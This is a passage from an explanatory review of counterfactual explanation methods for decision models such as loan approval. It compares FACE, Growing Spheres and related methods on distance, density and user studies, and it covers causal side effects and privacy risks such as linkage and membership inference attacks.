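The loan example shows how easily the ranking can change. The density-weighted row in the table below uses −log p and assumes a density of 0.1 on the edges to (0.50, 0.50), the same as on the edges to D. The outlier measure, which the C-CHVAE paper adapts from Laugel and colleagues, takes the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified record of its class and divides it by the distance from that record to its nearest neighbour in the class. The example assumes that C and D both repaid their loans.

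| Measure (lower is better) | Nearest counterfactual, (0.50, 0.50) | Record C |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 cost | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 cost | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 distance | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 |
| Density-weighted length | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Outlier measure | 0.25 | 0 |

Each method does best on the measure it was designed to minimise. No record that FACE returns can be closer in ℓ2 distance than the exact nearest counterfactual, which is chosen from all possible inputs, including the records. If FACE returns a closer point than Growing Spheres does, Growing Spheres must have missed the nearest one. Comparing ℓ2 distances can therefore show how well Growing Spheres searches, but not whether the nearest counterfactual is the better answer.

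Density-weighted length similarly favours FACE, because Growing Spheres does nothing to avoid sparse regions. FACE's advantage isn't guaranteed, though, because it finds the shortest density-weighted path only among those that end at a qualifying record. If the boundary ran through dense data close to the applicant, the path to a point just beyond it could be shorter than the path to any approved customer.

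FACE gets the best possible score on the outlier measure, 0, whenever it returns a correctly classified record, because that record is its own nearest neighbour.

Straight-line distance can also favour a change that looks absurd as advice. Hamer and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose shortest way across the boundary is to lower her credit score and slightly increase her bank balance. ℓ2 distance would rank this change first, even though it moves her away from the customers who got loans.

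Counting percentiles might seem fairer to both methods. In the C-CHVAE paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues define the total shift as the number of population percentiles a person must cross, summed over all features, and the maximum shift as the largest number for any one feature. In their hypothetical example, a bank has refused credit to a 22-year-old. Raising her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 would mean crossing 55 percentiles, and cutting her other loans from five to two would add 20, for a total of 75. Reducing her credit card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raising her savings from 200 to 600 would take 20 each, for a total of 40.

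But percentiles have their own bias, because the shift in a feature is the share of people between the old value and the new one. A change of a given size therefore counts as larger where people are crowded together, and crossing a range of incomes that nobody has counts as no change. FACE does nearly the reverse, penalizing paths that cross empty regions.

C-CHVAE's counterfactuals may have seemed harder to reach than those of Growing Spheres partly because the measure rates a move as harder when it passes through regions of the data with more people.

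## Which kind of answer serves the person who receives it

Researchers can measure distance, data support and speed without testing explanations on users. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) cites a review that found user evaluations in only about one in three studies of counterfactual explanations. The paper's experiment compared nearest counterfactuals with real records, which is close to the choice between Growing Spheres and FACE.

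### Learning a rule from counterfactuals

Kuhl and colleagues had people play an online game called Alien Zoo. The player feeds a pack of ten aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, without knowing which plants are nutritious. A decision tree turns each meal into a growth rate between 0 and 2, and the game multiplies the size of the pack by that rate. Only plants 2, 4 and 5 affect the rate. It rises with the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal also has one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

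The game lasts 12 rounds. After every second round, the player sees her last two meals next to meals that would have worked better. One group got the closest counterfactuals, while the other got what Kuhl and colleagues call "plausible" counterfactuals, which came from the model's training data.

The researchers expected the plausible group to learn more, but the closest group ended up with larger packs. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 26 for reasons such as inattention, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The gap between the groups widened over the rounds (p = 0.017), but the effect was small. The average difference over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.112).

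Kuhl and colleagues report significant differences between the groups only in the last two of the 12 rounds. The p-value for round 11, 0.012, seems to be uncorrected, and correcting for 12 rounds would raise it to about 0.14. The difference in round 12 would survive the correction.

Pack size is also an imperfect measure of understanding. The growth rates multiply, so a player who finds a good diet one round earlier can finish with twice as many aliens. A player can also copy the suggested meal into the next round without working out why it is better. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants mattered, the closest group classified 2.85 of the five correctly and the plausible group 3.21, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. The difference was not significant, but there is no sign in these scores that the closest group understood the rule better. The groups also found the explanations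 about equally helpful.

The result is little evidence for or against FACE's main argument, because the game had no dense regions. The full data set contained every combination of plants equally often, and the model was trained on a sample of 10,922 rows that covered at most a third of them. A meal in the training data was therefore no more typical than one outside it, and restricting the answers to real records made them more distant but no more realistic.

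Players also didn't know what a normal alien diet looks like, whereas most people know something about income and savings. The players could make any change, and changing one plant never affected another. The experiment supports the narrower claim that novices exploring an unfamiliar rule may do better with small changes than with large ones.

### Whether the usual measures predict what people like

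Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether automated measures match people's ratings. They generated counterfactuals for data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, using a method that favours points near typical members of the desired class. Then 167 people rated 85 of these counterfactuals on perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficiency of detail and satisfaction. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

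Two of the seven automated measures are directly relevant to choosing between the methods. "Proximity" is the ℓ1 distance from the original input, and "closeness" is the average distance to the five nearest training records. Across all 85 explanations, neither correlated more strongly than 0.1 with the combined rating. The only measure that correlated significantly, at 0.31, was a trust score that compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class.

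The overall figures don't show some differences between the data sets, since opposite patterns can cancel out when the data are pooled. For mushrooms, proximity, closeness and two other measures had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with some of the ratings. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant.

The mushroom results may show the opposite of what Liedeker and colleagues conclude, which is that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. On their scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. Understandability averaged 1.87, the lowest of the five averages, which would be a surprisingly bad result on a reversed scale. If they didn't reverse it, a negative correlation means that people gave better ratings to larger changes and to counterfactuals farther from the data.

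Liedeker and colleagues tried to predict people's ratings from all 127 combinations of the measures, using several kinds of model, but even the best kind did worse on average than guessing the mean rating. They had only 25 to 30 explanations per data set, too few to fit such models well or to detect moderate correlations reliably. The study makes it unlikely that any one measure closely tracks people's opinions in general, but it can't rule out a moderate link.

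People's judgements may be more informative. Liedeker and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Domnich and colleagues that used people's ratings of qualities such as feasibility and completeness to predict their satisfaction. Neither these ratings nor satisfaction shows whether anyone could follow the advice.

### Whether a path through records is a plan

Using FACE to give advice assumes that if real records form a dense path from x to the counterfactual, a person can move along it. Records of different people at a single time can't confirm this, because they don't show how any one person changes.

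Suppose one lender's customers save a little every year, while another lender's customers never change their savings. Data exported on a single day could still be identical for both lenders. FACE would then give the applicant the same path through A and B to C at both, although no customer of the second lender has ever moved along it.

Density can also mislead in the opposite direction. A region of the data looks sparse if few people enter it, but also if many people pass through it quickly. A student who becomes an engineer may go from a very low income to a high one in a month. Few records lie between the two incomes, so FACE penalises the jump, even if thousands of graduates make it every year.

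A real record still shows that at least one person has had that combination of features, which rules out contradictions like the one in the Mashable example, where the minimum rose but the average stayed the same. But it doesn't show that this applicant can reach the same combination, or what will happen to her other features when she tries.

### When changing one feature changes another

In the loan example, following the nearest counterfactual means raising income and savings by 0.20 each, while copying record C means raising income by 0.05 and savings by 0.45. Suppose the applicant makes exactly these changes, but her higher income also affects her savings. A better-paid job might let her save more, or it might require a move to a city where rent uses up some of her savings.

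| Side effect of extra income | After the nearest counterfactual's changes | Decision | After C's changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.50) | approved | (0.35, 0.75) | approved |
| Savings rise by half as much | (0.50, 0.60) | approved | (0.35, 0.775) | approved |
| Savings fall by half as much | (0.50, 0.40) | refused | (0.35, 0.725) | approved |

If savings fall, the lender refuses the applicant again even though she has made every change in the nearest counterfactual. If savings rise, she gets the loan but has worked harder than necessary. Raising her income by 0.27 would have been enough, since that would also have raised her savings by 0.13.

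C's changes work in all three cases because C is well inside the approved region and has almost the same income as the applicant. FACE didn't choose C for either reason. Copying the changes for D, the other approved customer, would fail in the last case, where the sum would be 0.975.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in 2021 that a search should account for the side effects of actions and look for the set that takes the least effort, rather than the nearest counterfactual. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) also argues that causal models can help make counterfactuals actionable.

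The survey by Karimi and colleagues lists other unstated assumptions of existing methods: the world works in a known and unchanging way, the classifier stays the same, and nothing changes except through the person's own actions. Rising rents could violate the last assumption while an applicant is still saving.

FACE addresses this with its conditions function, which works well for rules such as "age can't decrease". It works less well for side effects, because it can forbid a step but can't change where the step leads. The lender also couldn't forbid every step that raises income without lowering savings, because a careful applicant might offset the higher rent by spending less on other things.

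As a further defence, Small and colleagues write that counterfactual methods can weakly capture relationships between features, and that a full causal model can be prohibitively difficult to build. If income and savings usually rise together in the records, a path through dense data will tend to raise both. But the records can't show why they rise together. Older customers might have more of each, in which case a pay rise would not increase a young applicant's savings.

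### Comparing advice with changes that really happened

Data that follow the same people over time would allow a better test. Poyiadzi and colleagues left this to future work, and so did Small and colleagues, who planned to compare LocalFACE's paths with those patients had completed.

*Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* (Asemota and Hooker, 2024) introduces a measure that compares the change a counterfactual proposes with the changes people made in longitudinal data. For the loan applicant, a lender could check whether past customers had raised their savings by about 0.45 while their income hardly moved. The paper also uses the measure to generate counterfactuals, so that a search can favour changes that people have made before. This precedent is more relevant than FACE's because it concerns a change and not just a state. It still doesn't show that the customers caused the change themselves,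 or that someone in different circumstances could repeat it.

*TraCE* (Clark, Small and colleagues, 2023) studied how intensive care patients actually changed during 1,000 hospital stays, 500 that ended with the patient going home and 500 that ended in death. At each point in a stay, the researchers selected three records of patients who were ready to go home and three of patients who died. They scored the patient's next change on a scale from −1 to 1, mainly by its direction. A high score meant the patient was moving towards the records of those who went home and away from the records of those who died.

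The average score was 0.082 for patients who went home and −0.030 for those who died. The gap is roughly one standard deviation, so recovering patients do seem to move toward records of good outcomes. But part of the gap comes from how the "ready" records were chosen. They are the last measurements of patients who went home, so other patients who go home will naturally tend to end up near them. Clark and colleagues also measured straight-line directions, so they did not test whether patients follow the kind of dense path that FACE finds.

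### Keeping other routes open

Even without evidence that people follow them, paths can describe something that a single counterfactual can't: what happens if the person has to change plans. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, compare the paths to several counterfactuals and consider three properties:

- Agency is the number of different counterfactuals that the person can still choose between as she moves along a path.
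- Loss of opportunity is how many of them a step puts out of reach, unless she backtracks. A full-time job, for example, may rule out going to university.
- Choice complexity depends on how early the person has to commit to one route. If several paths share their first steps, she can decide later.

They combine these in a measure called opportunity potential. For straight paths, let z_a be the change from x to counterfactual a, and z_b the change from x to counterfactual b. The potential of a with respect to b is

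(z_a · z_b) / (z_a · z_a),

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. It gives the share of the path to a along which the person is also getting closer to b. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the fraction, which would wrongly give a score of 0 to two counterfactuals in the same direction.)

In the loan example, the change to C is (0.05, 0.45) and the change to D is (0.25, 0.25). The path to C has a potential of 0.125/0.205 = 0.61 with respect to D, so the applicant gets closer to D for the first 61% of the way and then moves away from it. The path to D has a potential of 1 with respect to C, so if she heads for D and finds that she can't raise her income any further, she is still closer to C than when she started. FACE selects C because the route to it runs through dense data, but heading for D makes it easier for her to switch targets partway.

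The best time to have options depends on the situation. Sokol and colleagues point out that early branching lets a doctor choose between initial treatments, while late branching lets her adjust a treatment to the patient's response. They set this preference with a parameter, γ. They write that a γ above 1 rewards early branching, but their formula multiplies the score at step i by γ^(i−1), so a γ above 1 gives later steps more weight.

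The FACELIFT method builds on FACE's nearest-neighbour graph but weights edges by distance alone. It finds the five nearest counterfactuals in the graph and returns the one with the highest opportunity potential. The table compares it with FACE and Growing Spheres on three data sets.

| Data set | FACE: distance, potential | Growing Spheres: distance, potential | FACELIFT: distance, potential |
|---|---|---|---|
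| German credit | 2.16, 0.31 | 1.68, 0.36 | 2.40, 0.61 |
| Adult | 3.59, 0.30 | 2.64, 0.38 | 3.71, 0.82 |
| Credit default | 1.10, 0.21 | 0.58, 0.27 | 1.28, 0.73 |

FACE's counterfactuals were farther away than those of Growing Spheres and had less opportunity potential. A dense route to one counterfactual evidently doesn't guarantee good access to others. Growing Spheres doesn't produce routes, so Sokol and colleagues constructed them afterwards with a separate procedure.

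FACELIFT's large lead in opportunity potential is less informative, because FACELIFT selects for it and so should score well. The comparison also used different sets of alternatives. For FACE and Growing Spheres, the alternative counterfactuals had to be at least one unit apart, while FACELIFT's were the candidates it had ranked lower. If those were close together, moving towards one would also bring the person closer to the rest. This weakness applies to the measure in general, since five nearly identical counterfactuals would get an excellent score but offer hardly any choice.

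Sokol and colleagues didn't test their method on users. They acknowledge that more options could overwhelm people and suggest grouping similar paths. They also left causal effects to future work, so a route that seems to keep an option available might remove it through a side effect.

### Whose data the answer reveals

An explanation also affects people other than the applicant. FACE's path shows her the records of three other customers, A, B and C, whereas Growing Spheres returns an invented point.

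Removing names from the records isn't enough to protect customers. Suppose the lender's data also include age, postcode and occupation. The applicant might recognise C as the only dentist of that age in her street, and would then know C's savings. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack, in which an attacker combines what they already know about a person with an explanation that contains that person's data.

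They propose making the explanation k-anonymous by replacing exact values with broader ones until the description fits at least k people. This can make the advice less reliable. To hide C and D behind one description, the lender could give an income of 0.35 to 0.55 and savings of 0.55 to 0.75. Both customers got their loans, but someone at the bottom of both ranges would have a sum of only 0.90. The lender would refuse one in eight of the combinations in those ranges. Goethals and colleagues therefore also measure how well a generalised explanation preserves the desired outcome.

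An invented point can also reveal private information. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with a particular disease, the answer could disclose a diagnosis. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) describes two attacks by Pawelczyk and colleagues that use the distance between a record and its counterfactual. The attacks work because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so an unusually large distance suggests that the record was among them.

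Growing Spheres searches for this distance, so an attacker could use its result, although with many features, sampling error would probably make the result less informative. The same paper notes that counterfactuals can also help an attacker build an accurate copy of the model, which is a risk for the lender rather than its customers.

These attacks need access to the model or its explanations for chosen records. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks Against Synthetic Data*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) showed that adapted attacks on synthetic data can infer membership from a set of counterfactuals alone, without querying the model. Methods such as DAACE that return invented points do not hand over customers' records, but they may still reveal who was in the data.
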